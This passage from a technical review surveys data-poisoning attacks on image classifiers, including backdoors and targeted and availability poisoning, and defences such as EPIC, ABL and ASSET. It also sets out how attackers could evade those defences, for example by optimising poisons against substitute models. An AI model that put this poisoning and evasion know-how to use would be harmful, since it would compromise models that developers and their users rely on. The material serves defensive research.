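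Its main weakness is that the shortcut has to be the right size. In a network smaller than the ResNet-18, WaNet's success rate fell to 1.33% with a two-block shortcut, but was 81.71% with one block and 80.41% with three. Removing a component that focuses the shortcut on particular parts of the image weakened the defence similarly. A shortcut that is too weak cannot reliably learn a complicated trigger, while one that is too strong becomes confident so early that the weighting passes the poisoned examples to the main network.

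Zhu, Wang and colleagues give a rule for matching the shortcut to the main network, and it worked on several architectures. They also suggest adjusting the shortcut when a new attack appears. A developer who doesn't know whether there is an attack would find this hard, because accuracy on clean images barely changed when the defence failed against WaNet.

The method needs no trusted images. Instead of a burn-in phase, it relies on the assumption that a backdoor is simple enough for a small network to learn first. This is closely related to ABL's assumption that networks learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones.

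### Finding poison by its gradient

Targeted poison, like the dog pictures that made a network misclassify an otter, often has no trigger for the model to learn quickly. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) examine gradients instead in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. Their defence, EPIC, counters attacks like Geiping and colleagues', in which the poison's gradient resembles that of the mislabelled target.

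Most of the poisoned images contribute little when the victim trains from scratch. Yang and colleagues took 500 of them and looked for the smallest group that was enough for the attack to succeed, and without which the rest would fail. They call these the effective poisons. Only 8%, or about 40 images, were effective in training from scratch, compared with about 90% in transfer learning, where the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a new last layer.

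Their explanation is that when the whole network trains, an attacker has to match a gradient with very many dimensions, and small pixel changes can do this for only a few images. The gradient of a single layer has far fewer dimensions and is easier to match. This is plausible, but the two percentages seem to come from different attacks, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. "Smallest" is also only approximate, because nobody could test every subset of 500 images.

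Effective poisons become isolated during training. Each starts as an ordinary picture of a dog, say, and its gradient moves away from those of other dogs towards that of the mislabelled otter. Since they start from different pictures, their gradients also differ from each other. It may seem odd that gradients can all approach the same target without being close together, but this is common in high dimensions. Suppose that $n$ gradients of equal length each have a cosine similarity of $a$ with the target, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and that they otherwise point in unrelated directions. Any two of them then have a similarity of only $a^2$, while the similarity between their average and the target is

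$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a^2)/n}}$$

For 40 gradients with $a = 0.3$, any two have a similarity of 0.09, but the average of all 40 has a similarity of 0.89 with the target. The attack needs only the average to match, so the individual poisons can be far apart.

EPIC looks for these isolated examples as follows:

1. The model trains on the whole dataset for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. For each example, the method calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. This costs little more than calculating the loss, and it captures most of the variation between full gradients.
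3. Within each class, the method chooses a set of medoids, which are real examples that serve as the centres of groups. In the main versions, 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples become medoids.
4. It assigns every example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
5. It permanently removes every medoid to which no other example was assigned.
6. Training continues on the remaining data, and the method repeats steps 2 to 5 at regular intervals, every ten epochs in a 200-epoch run.

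For step 3, the method tries to find the set $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_i \max_{j \in S} \big(c_0 - \|g_i - g_j\|\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $c_0$ is a constant at least as large as any distance between two gradients. The total is high when every example has a medoid nearby. Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so EPIC adds one medoid at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total most. An isolated example often becomes a medoid because no other example can represent it well, and then it has no followers.

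Removing examples by loss or confidence worked less well than this procedure. Yang and colleagues tried removing the examples with the highest loss and, separately, those in which the model had the least confidence. Both rules removed more clean data and failed to eliminate the effective poisons, which could lie inside either class or on the boundary between them at different points in training. The experiment didn't test removing the examples with the *lowest* loss, the signal ABL uses.

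### How well does EPIC work, and what does it cost?

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 100 versions of CIFAR-10 poisoned with Geiping and colleagues' attack, each with 500 poisoned images and one target. The results after 200 epochs of training from scratch were as follows.

| Share of examples chosen as medoids | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45 | 94.95 |
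| 10% | 2.3 | 92.50 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 89.71 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 87.05 |

The smallest setting gives most of the benefit. Raising it from 10% to 30% prevents the attack on one or two more targets in a hundred but lowers accuracy by over five points. In their summary of results, Yang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 90.26%, a loss of almost five points. EPIC added between 10 and 32 minutes to a 78-minute run.

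EPIC also worked when the attacker could change each pixel twice as much. In 40-epoch runs, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with no defence, 10% with the smallest medoid setting and never with the 20% setting. Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also works by matching gradients, EPIC reduced the success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, and accuracy fell from 94.42% to 88.28%.

Yang and colleagues prove that removing isolated examples has a limited effect on training, under certain conditions on the loss. If $\rho$ is the largest resulting change in the size of the gradient, the bound is

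$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le (1 - \eta\mu)^t \mathcal{L}(\theta_0) + \frac{2\rho\,\nabla_{\max} - \rho^2}{2\mu}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and $\mu$ describes how steep the loss is when it is still high. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is what removing data adds to the bound, and it is small when $\rho$ is small. The bound applies to training loss, so it doesn't rule out the fall in test accuracy seen in the experiments. It also doesn't show whether the removed examples include the poison.

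Instead of a burn-in phase, EPIC relies on the assumption that the gradients of effective poisons will become isolated before the attack succeeds, and that those of most useful clean examples will not. Its warm-up period looks similar to a burn-in phase, but the model trains on the poisoned data throughout. A clean but unusual photograph of a frog can also have an isolated gradient, which is probably one reason for the loss of accuracy.

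### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker can try to violate each of these assumptions. To evade ABL, the attacker would need poison that the model learns slowly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* acknowledged this but left such attacks to future work, on the grounds that nobody yet knew how to design them without controlling the training.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against an attacker who copies one clean picture of an aeroplane many times. The model learns the copies quickly, and the attacker hopes the defence will isolate them instead of the poison. The backdoor failed, with an attack success rate at or below 2.57%, but accuracy fell slightly, to between 88% and 92%. The test is fairly mild because it adds a distraction without making the poison slower to learn.

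Zhu, Wang and colleagues attacked the decoy more directly. In three tests, the attacker trained a substitute model and optimised a separate, barely visible change to each poisoned image, as follows:

- **Slower learning:** The attacker chose changes that kept the substitute uncertain about the poison. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it.
- **Avoiding the shortcut:** The attacker gave the substitute its own shortcut and made the poison hard for it to learn. The defence reduced the success rate from 99.84% to 0.01%.
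- **Resembling clean images:** The attacker made the features of each poisoned image close to those of the original. The defence reduced the success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the changes worked on the substitute but didn't carry over to a new model with different random parameters. This is good evidence against these particular attacks but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do, since the poisons of Fowl and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues did carry over to newly trained networks. An attacker might do better by optimising the changes against many substitutes at once.

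To get past EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients stay close together, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues think that controlling the gradients throughout training would take too much computation and could weaken the attack. They think choosing the original pictures carefully is more promising, but they didn't test either approach.

### Using a trusted set instead

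Some defences replace the burn-in phase with a small trusted set. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes one of them, Adaptively Splitting Dataset, as a refinement of ABL's isolation step that keeps moving examples between a clean pool and a suspect pool. In tests by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, it used 0.2% of the training data as trusted examples, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. Two other methods, ESTI and PDB, used 1% and 10% respectively.

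A trusted set didn't guarantee a better result. With the ResNet-18, the average attack success rate was 20.52% for Adaptively Splitting Dataset and 11.82% for ESTI, compared with 0.44% for the decoy. PDB reduced the attack success rate to 1.50%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 81.70%, nearly 12 points below the decoy's. Even with a few trusted images as examples of clean data, a defence still needs a signal that separates clean data from poison.

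## Does a signal that finds one kind of poison find the others?

A signal that finds one kind of poison often misses others, and sometimes it points to the wrong examples. Low loss early in training is a warning sign of a backdoor, but researchers who clean up labelling mistakes treat it as evidence that a label is correct. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset can't tell whether to remove the low-loss examples or keep them.

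### Wrong labels late, backdoors early

The research on wrong labels is older. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained a ResNet-34. At first, the network predicted the true class for many images with wrong labels, but later it memorised the wrong labels.

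This happens because each image's contribution to the gradient is scaled by $p - y$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a class, and $y$ is 1 if the label names that class and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are two classes and 100 very similar pictures of frogs, 80 labelled "frog" and 20 labelled "truck". An untrained model gives "frog" a probability of 0.5, so each picture pulls with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 40 from the correct labels and 10 from the wrong ones. Once the model gives "frog" 0.95, each correct label pulls with a strength of only 0.05, or 4 in total, while each wrong label pulls with a strength of 0.95, or 19 in total. The model then starts to fit the wrong labels, using whatever small details set those pictures apart.

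Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that a linear classifier separating two tight clusters goes through the same two stages when the data have somewhat fewer dimensions than examples. For neural networks, *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that the gradients of clean and mislabelled examples point in broadly opposite directions at the start of training.

Many backdoor images also have wrong labels, but models usually learn them early, probably because the same patch always comes with the same label. Random labelling mistakes share no such pattern, so the model has to memorise them one by one. *DLP* (2024) reports that poisoned images reach higher training accuracy than clean ones early on, whether or not the attacker changes the labels.

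In the *BackdoorBench* experiments, more poison or a more obvious trigger made the loss on poisoned images fall faster, which strengthens the signal for a defender who monitors the loss. Poisoned images also had larger gradients than clean ones, but more poison or a more obvious trigger made those gradients smaller. A defender who looks for large gradients could therefore find a strong backdoor harder to detect than a weak one.

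In some BadNets runs, however, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, even though the attack worked on test images. The researchers suspect that random cropping during training sometimes cut off the small patch. Without its patch, a BadNets image is just a mislabelled picture, so the same image could behave like a backdoor in one epoch and like a labelling mistake in the next.

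Networks don't always learn wrong labels late in training. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorise human annotators' mistakes more easily than artificial ones, because people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures. These mistakes share patterns that a network can learn.

The conflict has practical consequences because the rule that low loss means a correct label is still widely used. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of a vast number of methods. One of them, Co-teaching, trains two networks, each on the examples that have a low loss in the other. On a backdoored dataset, it would probably keep the poison and drop the difficult clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger also select examples with low loss, but they keep the lowest-loss half of the data to concentrate the poison.

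Liu, Razavian and colleagues built a defence that compares the model with its own past, as Memorization Discrepancy does. They add a term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 - \langle p_i, t_i \rangle\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's current prediction for example $i$, $t_i$ is a target computed from its earlier predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The inner product $\langle p_i, t_i \rangle$ is large when the two agree, which lowers the loss. The new term helps with wrong labels because the model's early predictions are often right. But if the model has learned a backdoor within two epochs, its earlier predictions already match the attacker's label, and the new term would strengthen the backdoor.

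### Availability poisons that work fast

In availability poisoning, poisons that a network learns faster tend to do more damage. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They measured learning speed by the first epoch after which the training loss was below 0.5. This threshold was arbitrary but workable, since nearly 85% of the poisons reached it by epoch 10.

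Their measure of damage was peak accuracy, the highest test accuracy at any point in the run. A developer can often get close to the peak by early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. Poisons that the network learned faster had lower peaks. Final accuracy, the usual measure, can hide large differences:

| Poison | Final accuracy (%) | Peak accuracy (%) |
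|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues' method, 250 optimisation steps | 8.15 | 57.30 |
| The same method, 100 steps | 11.59 | 45.02 |
| Fine-grained random noise, one pattern per class | 11.64 | 66.58 |
| Four coloured squares, one pattern per class | 11.45 | 24.51 |

All four poisons look about equally harmful at the end of training, but their effects differ at earlier checkpoints. A developer who stopped at epoch 8 would have a model with 57.3% accuracy on the first dataset, seven times the final figure. With the coloured squares, no checkpoint exceeded 24.51%. Each class has its own faint arrangement of squares, which works rather like a separate backdoor trigger, and the network learns the squares instead of the objects.

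An early checkpoint might therefore be a useful reference for the slower poisons, but for the fastest there is no undamaged checkpoint. Early stopping also needs clean held-out images. If the developer takes these from the poisoned dataset, they contain the same patterns as the training images, and the late checkpoints would probably score best on them.

Low loss can help find backdoored images, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared whole datasets in which every image was poisoned, so learning speed couldn't separate poisoned images from clean ones. On such a dataset, Anti-Backdoor Learning would isolate 500 poisoned images and leave the other 49,500 in place.

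How often a poison fools clean models doesn't reliably predict the damage it does in training either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested altered images on four networks trained on clean data. The 250-step poison fooled them 91.70% of the time on average, and a poison that combined colour changes, small distortions and pixel noise did so 91.13% of the time. Training on the first poison gave a final accuracy of 8.15%, compared with 80.00% for the second.

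### Targeted poisons and their victims

High loss or low confidence may not be enough to identify targeted poison. Neither was enough to find the effective poisons in tests of EPIC, a gradient-based defence. Those poisons could be found because their gradients were isolated from those of other examples, so targeted attacks do leave some trace in training.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, look at the attacker's target instead. In their view, these attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level", so a defender should work out which test images are easiest to attack and protect those. They score each image by its ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the fraction of predictions for that image that are correct during clean training. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs and checked the prediction after every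 epoch, so each score is based on 4,000 predictions.

They then ran 72,000 attacks using Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, poisoning 1% of the training data. The attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time against the 50 plane images with the lowest scores and 47.28% against the 50 with the highest. The usual practice of averaging over random targets hides this difference.

EPA, which reflects how the model behaved during training, revealed a difference in vulnerability that the finished model's confidence did not. In one test, Xu and colleagues compared two groups of plane pictures that clean models classified with almost complete confidence at the end of training. The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.9955 and 90.5% of the time in the group with an average of 0.9249, even though final confidence was slightly higher in the second group.

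The score works best at the extremes. For 200 randomly chosen plane pictures, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, though it was −0.511 for another attack, Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the score failed. In one comparison, gradient matching succeeded against 65.6% of the high-scoring images and 25.0% of the low-scoring ones, when high-scoring images should have been harder to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

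The method also assumes that the defender has a clean training set and knows which test images matter. It can help the defender decide which predictions to double-check, but it can't find the poison. It also shows that "stands out during training" can describe either the poisoned training images or the test image they are meant to affect.

### The signals side by side

The table compares signals by the attacker's objective and includes accidental labelling mistakes for reference. The model trains on a fixed dataset in every row except the stream row. A dash means there appears to be no published measurement.

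| Kind of bad data | Loss | Gradient | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental wrong labels | Falls late | Opposes the clean gradient at first, later dominates | Moves from the true class to the wrong label |
| Backdoor | Usually falls early | Larger than for clean images | Rarely reverts once the model has learned the attacker's label |
| Availability, whole dataset | Falls sooner for poisons that do more damage | — | — |
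| Availability, accumulative attack on a stream | Rises during the attack | Attacker turns it against the clean gradient | Usually larger than for clean images |
| Targeted | High loss doesn't identify the poison; low loss untested | Effective poisons become isolated in their class | — |

The backdoor entry on output change comes from *BackdoorBench*, which counted how often a model got a training example right in one epoch and wrong in the next. This is a different measure from Memorization Discrepancy, which nobody seems to have tested on backdoors or targeted poison.

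No column gives a rule that works for all five rows. The gradient column also combines separate measurements of size, direction and distance from other examples, so a defence that uses one doesn't automatically benefit from the others.

### Backdoors also differ from each other

The single backdoor row hides a lot of variety. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, followed several backdoors through training using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

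$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t) \log \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

The mutual information $I(X;T)$ measures how much detail about the input image $X$ the network retains in $T$, the output of its last hidden layer. It is zero when $X$ and $T$ are unrelated. The paper also measures how much information $T$ contains about the network's own prediction, and treats this as a sign of confidence.

They divide training into four phases. The network takes in more detail during early learning, reaches the transition when $I(X;T)$ is near its peak, discards details it doesn't need during compression, and settles in the final phase. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and added random noise inside the network to make the measurements meaningful.

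With 10% of the data poisoned, two common backdoors had opposite effects on how much information the network kept. It kept more for BadNets images than for clean ones, even after compression. Liu, Zhang and colleagues think the network stores both the patch and the original object. For images with Blend's faint overlay, it kept less than for clean images from the start and almost none by the end, apparently because it discarded the object and kept only the trigger.

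WaNet images, which the attacker warps slightly, looked much like clean ones early in training and lost a moderate amount of information later. In a clean-label attack that combines a patch with small pixel changes, poisoned images ended up with less information than clean images of the same class. A rule based on high or low retained information would therefore catch some backdoors and miss others, and the best time to apply it would depend on the attack.

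Liu, Zhang and colleagues also calculated a stealth score, the average gap between the attacked class and the clean classes over the four phases. A lower score means a stealthier attack. With 10% poison, BadNets scored 0.28, the lowest of six attacks, although its patch is plainly visible. FTrojan, whose changes are practically invisible to people, scored highest, at 0.55. The ranking changed on the SVHN house numbers, where the clean-label attack scored lower than BadNets.

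BadNets is also one of the easiest attacks to find by early loss, so even two measurements of the same training run can differ on how conspicuous a poison is. Defenders cannot yet use the stealth score to detect poison, because calculating it requires knowing which images are poisoned. They could monitor whole classes instead, but when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, the attacked class ended up retaining almost the same amount of information as the others.

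### Is a backdoor different from an ordinary feature?

So far, the problem has been to find the right measurement. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no measurement can be enough by itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes the model more likely to predict a certain class.
2. Ordinary features do the same. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes "deer" more likely, although nobody has poisoned either dataset.
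3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like an ordinary feature. In one demonstration, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat".
4. Nobody has a precise description of natural images that would show which patterns belong in a dataset and which don't.
5. Without further assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender therefore cannot tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature.

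The examples are convincing illustrations, but they don't formally prove impossibility. The fourth premise is also weaker for a defender with trusted data. If hats and cats are unrelated in a large trusted set but closely related in newly collected data, the defender has a reason to investigate. This still assumes that the trusted set is representative.

Khaddaj and colleagues then look at what existing defences assume. Some assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can design the poison to mix with clean images. Others assume that the trigger is small or simple, but a trigger can be a hat, which is neither. Still others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, but clean-label poison can help.

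Using learning speed to detect poison relies on the same kind of assumption. Early loss identifies patterns that are easy to learn, and some of those are legitimate. When Arpit and colleagues trained a small network 100 times, for one epoch each time, it classified many real examples correctly in almost every run. Zhao and Wressnegger also note that some clean images end training with losses similar to those of poisoned ones.

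### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by what happens when one more training example has the feature. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average score for the given label on examples with that feature, when exactly $k$ training examples have it and the example being scored isn't among them. The strength is

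$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If $p$ training examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that also appears in $p$ examples. Here $\delta$ is a positive margin and $\alpha$ is a fraction such as one half.

This assumption is attractive because it is tied to the attack's success. A model that has never seen the trigger shouldn't respond to it as the attacker wants, while a model trained on all $p$ poisoned examples should, so the trigger's strength must be high at some number of poisoned examples between zero and $p$. If an ordinary feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger, so the defender would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

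This justification guarantees a steep rise somewhere between 0 and $p$ examples, but the assumption requires one at $\alpha p$. The gap showed up in one experiment, where the attacker poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and Khaddaj and colleagues measured strength using random halves of the dataset. Half of the poison was already enough for the backdoor to work fully, so adding more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. A ranking by strength put a poisoned image above a clean one only 60.9% of the time. With random subsets of 30% instead, this rose to 99.34%. In the other seven settings, random halves gave at least 97%.

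The defence based on this assumption trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data and estimated how much each training example affected the prediction for every other. It then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another and removed the 10% of the data that appeared most often in such groups (20% in the setting with the gap). In the first setting, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 19.90% to 85.06%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. In the hardest setting for the rival methods, a clean-label attack, accuracy on images with the trigger reached 84.66%, compared with 71.93% for the best alternative.

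These are good results, but training 100,000 networks is too expensive for most developers. The method also detects the strongest feature whether or not an attacker put it there, so on a clean dataset it would remove useful examples. The assumption also may not hold for attacks with other objectives. Fowl and colleagues' poison alters every image in the dataset, and the dog pictures in Geiping and colleagues' attack share no trigger that could count as a feature.

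### Does Memorization Discrepancy detect a conflict of objectives?

Zhu and colleagues hoped their measure would apply more broadly, because they argued that it reflects a conflict between the learner, who wants a low loss on clean data, and the attacker, who wants a high one. This explanation doesn't depend on how the attacker makes the poison, and they found some support for it. When they generated accumulative poison with three different loss functions, their defence kept accuracy after the trigger batch between 77.3% and 79.3%. But all three attacks had the same objective, so the test shows that the defence can cope with different ways of making poison but doesn't show whether it can cope with attacks that have other objectives.

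The explanation fits availability poisoning well, because the attacker wants the outcome the learner is trying to avoid. A backdoor attacker doesn't want that outcome, since part of Khaddaj and colleagues' definition of a backdoor is that performance on clean inputs should stay about the same. In their eight settings, undefended models still had 86% to 87% accuracy on ordinary images, while accuracy on images with the trigger fell as low as 10.67%. The attacker's and learner's goals conflict even less in a targeted attack, which may concern a single test image.

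The mathematics has the same limitation. Written as a formula, the starting assumption of the theorem by Zhu and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{D}\big(f(\hat{x};\theta^t), f(x;\theta^t)\big) \propto \mathcal{L}_{\text{attacker}} - \mathcal{L}(S;\theta^t)$$

The left side is how much the model's outputs differ between a poisoned image and its clean original. On the right, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attacker}}$ is the clean-data loss that the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}(S;\theta^t)$ is the current loss on clean data. Suppose the current loss is 0.3. An availability attacker might want 3.0, a gap of 2.7. A backdoor attacker wants the loss to stay at 0.3, so the gap is zero and the formula gives no difference in output. Yet a working trigger might change the output from a 99% probability of "frog" to a 99% probability of "truck", a divergence of about 4.5. Earlier in training, when the clean loss is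 perhaps 1.5, the right side would be −1.2 for the backdoor attacker, but a divergence can't be negative.

The explanation still fails if we measure the conflict on images with the trigger, which the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The learner's objective is to fit its training data, which now includes images with the trigger and the attacker's label, so its objective matches the attacker's on those images.

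This undermines the explanation, but the measure might still find some backdoors. Suppose BadNets images arrive on a stream after a clean burn-in phase. At first, neither the old checkpoint nor the current model has learned to associate the patch with the attacker's class, so their predictions should be similar and the score should be low. As the current model learns the backdoor, it starts to predict the attacker's class while the old checkpoint still predicts the original one, so the score should rise. The defence would therefore react only after the model had begun to learn the backdoor, and would have to act before the attack became reliable.

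For targeted poison, even the direction of the change is unclear. The altered dog pictures still have the label "dog", and the attacker needs their gradients to point a certain way, which doesn't require the model to make unusual predictions for those pictures. Zhu and colleagues suggest that detection could be extended to other kinds of poison by looking for signs specific to each objective. For targeted poison, checking gradients is more promising than checking outputs.

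## Does a defence survive a change in how the model is trained?

Researchers usually test defences for fixed datasets by training an image network from scratch on labelled pictures. Many developers instead start from a network that someone else has trained, which changes how quickly the model learns the poison and can limit what the defender can compute. Some detectors that find nearly all the poison when a model is trained from scratch find almost none after such a change.

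### Four ways to train a classifier

An image network has two parts. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The head, the last layer or last few layers, turns the features into class probabilities.

In supervised training from scratch, both parts learn together from labelled pictures. In self-supervised pretraining, the encoder learns from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning, a common approach, trains the encoder to give two altered copies of the same picture similar features and different pictures dissimilar ones. Another approach hides part of each picture and trains the network to fill it in. The developer then trains a head on a smaller labelled dataset. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning only the unlabelled pictures.

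Transfer learning starts from a pretrained encoder. In full fine-tuning, the developer updates every parameter on a new labelled dataset. In head-only training, the developer freezes the encoder and updates only the head, which takes much less memory and computing time.

Unlike a model from a trusted burn-in phase, a pretrained encoder may already contain a backdoor, because developers often download encoders from strangers.

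### Moving detectors to another way of training

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a backdoor detector and compares it with seven existing ones in 56 attack settings. Four of the seven (spectral signatures, Spectre, Beatrix and activation clustering) look for images with unusual features. Strip looks for images whose predictions hardly change when the images are altered. The other two are the early-loss rule from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and a newer method, confusion training.

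In confusion training, the defender trains a model on the untrusted data and, at the same time, on a trusted set with deliberately random labels:

$$\lambda\,\ell(\text{untrusted images, given labels}) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(\text{trusted images, random labels})$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The random labels stop the model from learning what frogs and trucks look like, but they don't disrupt the connection between a trigger and the attacker's class, because no trusted image carries the trigger. An image is therefore suspicious if the model still predicts its given label.

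When Pan and colleagues trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, confusion training found at least 95% of the poisoned images in six of seven attacks. It found none of the 25 images poisoned by Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger resembles the ordinary features of the target class. Of the other existing detectors, only Beatrix found any of these images.

The next table compares training from scratch with transfer learning from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. In every case, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training images. The figures for training from scratch are derived from the number of poisoned images each detector missed.

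| Poison found (%) | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, full fine-tuning | Blended, from scratch | Blended, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 91.8 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 11.6 |
| Spectre | 98.3 | 85.1 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| Beatrix | 98.9 | 64.4 | 99.7 | 13.1 |
| Activation clustering | 89.1 | 21.6 | 96.9 | 0.6 |
| Strip | 96.7 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 67.1 |
| Early loss | 54.1 | 59.8 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
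| Confusion training | 99.8 | 94.6 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| ASSET | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

The four feature-based detectors did worse in both kinds of transfer learning, and three of them nearly stopped working when only the last layer was trainable. Pan and colleagues found that the features of clean and poisoned images overlapped more after transfer learning than after training from scratch, so the detectors had fewer outliers to find.

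The early-loss rule looks unaffected by the change in training, but it was not very effective to begin with. In the transfer tests it flagged about 30% of all images, and flagging that many at random would have found about 30% of the poison. Against the Blended attack, spectral signatures found less poison than flagging the same number of images at random would have.

The zero for confusion training may exaggerate its weakness. On STL-10, a smaller image collection, it found 98.7% of the Blended poison when only the last layer was trainable, though with a different pretrained network. The method therefore seems able to work in this setting, but not reliably. Even a high detection rate does not guarantee safety. In full fine-tuning, confusion training found 94.6% of the BadNets poison, but the images it missed were enough for the attack to succeed 93.2% of the time.

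Self-supervised pretraining appears to be harder still to defend. Confusion training and Strip need labels, so Pan and colleagues could adapt only the other five detectors. Averaged over three attacks, the best detector, Beatrix, found 25.7% of the poison, and two others found about 1%. However, two of the three attacks worked less than 10% of the time even without a defence. If the model hardly responds to a trigger, a detector that relies on the model's behaviour has little to detect. The third attack, CTRL, succeeded 81.4% of the time. Beatrix found 73.4% of its poison, and removing the flagged images lowered the success rate to 16.8%. Beatrix's average therefore understates how well it worked against the only attack that posed a serious threat.

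### How ASSET forces a difference in loss

The new detector, ASSET, trains a separate network to give poison a high loss and clean images a low one, rather than relying on poison to behave differently during ordinary training. The defender needs a small set of trusted images, which can be unlabelled. Pan and colleagues used 1,000.

Each round has two steps. The first lowers a loss on a batch of trusted images, and the second raises a loss on a batch of suspects:

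$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}(\text{trusted};\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta' + \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{max}}(\text{suspects};\theta')$$

where $\theta$ is the detector's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. Some suspects are really clean, but they resemble the trusted images, so for them the two steps roughly cancel out. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the trusted set, so their loss keeps rising.

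For the first step, ASSET uses the variance of the network's raw scores for the $k$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the score for class $i$, and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average score. With three classes, scores of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while scores of 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8. This calculation needs no label, so the method also works for self-supervised pretraining. The second step can use the same loss or, if the images have labels, the ordinary classification loss.

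The simplest version of ASSET treats the whole dataset as suspect. It found 96.6% of BadNets poison when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data, but only 39.0% at a 5% poisoning rate, because each batch then contains few poisoned images. ASSET therefore uses a second, much smaller network to choose the suspect images. This network receives the outputs of a model trained on the poisoned data, and is trained to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for untrusted ones. Because clean images appear in both groups, the images it most confidently labels 1 are mostly poisoned. With this addition, ASSET found 99.5% of the poison at the 5% rate.

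ASSET sets its final threshold by fitting a bell curve to the losses of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. It then flags every image whose loss is too high for that curve. The defender doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned, provided that it is no more than half.

Pan and colleagues report that ASSET's average detection rate was higher than the best earlier method's by 69.3% in self-supervised learning and 33.2% in transfer learning. The first figure is the difference in percentage points between ASSET's 95.0% and Beatrix's 25.7%. The transfer learning figure doesn't match their detailed results. On CIFAR-10, ASSET averaged 97.2% and Spectre 70.4%, a gap of 26.8 points. On STL-10, confusion training averaged 94.0%, 2.8 points below ASSET.

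ASSET still depends heavily on its trusted set. It found 98.2% of BadNets poison with only ten clean images, but only 0.16% with 1,000 trusted images when ten of them were poisoned. It also failed completely when the trusted images were traffic signs instead of CIFAR-10 pictures.

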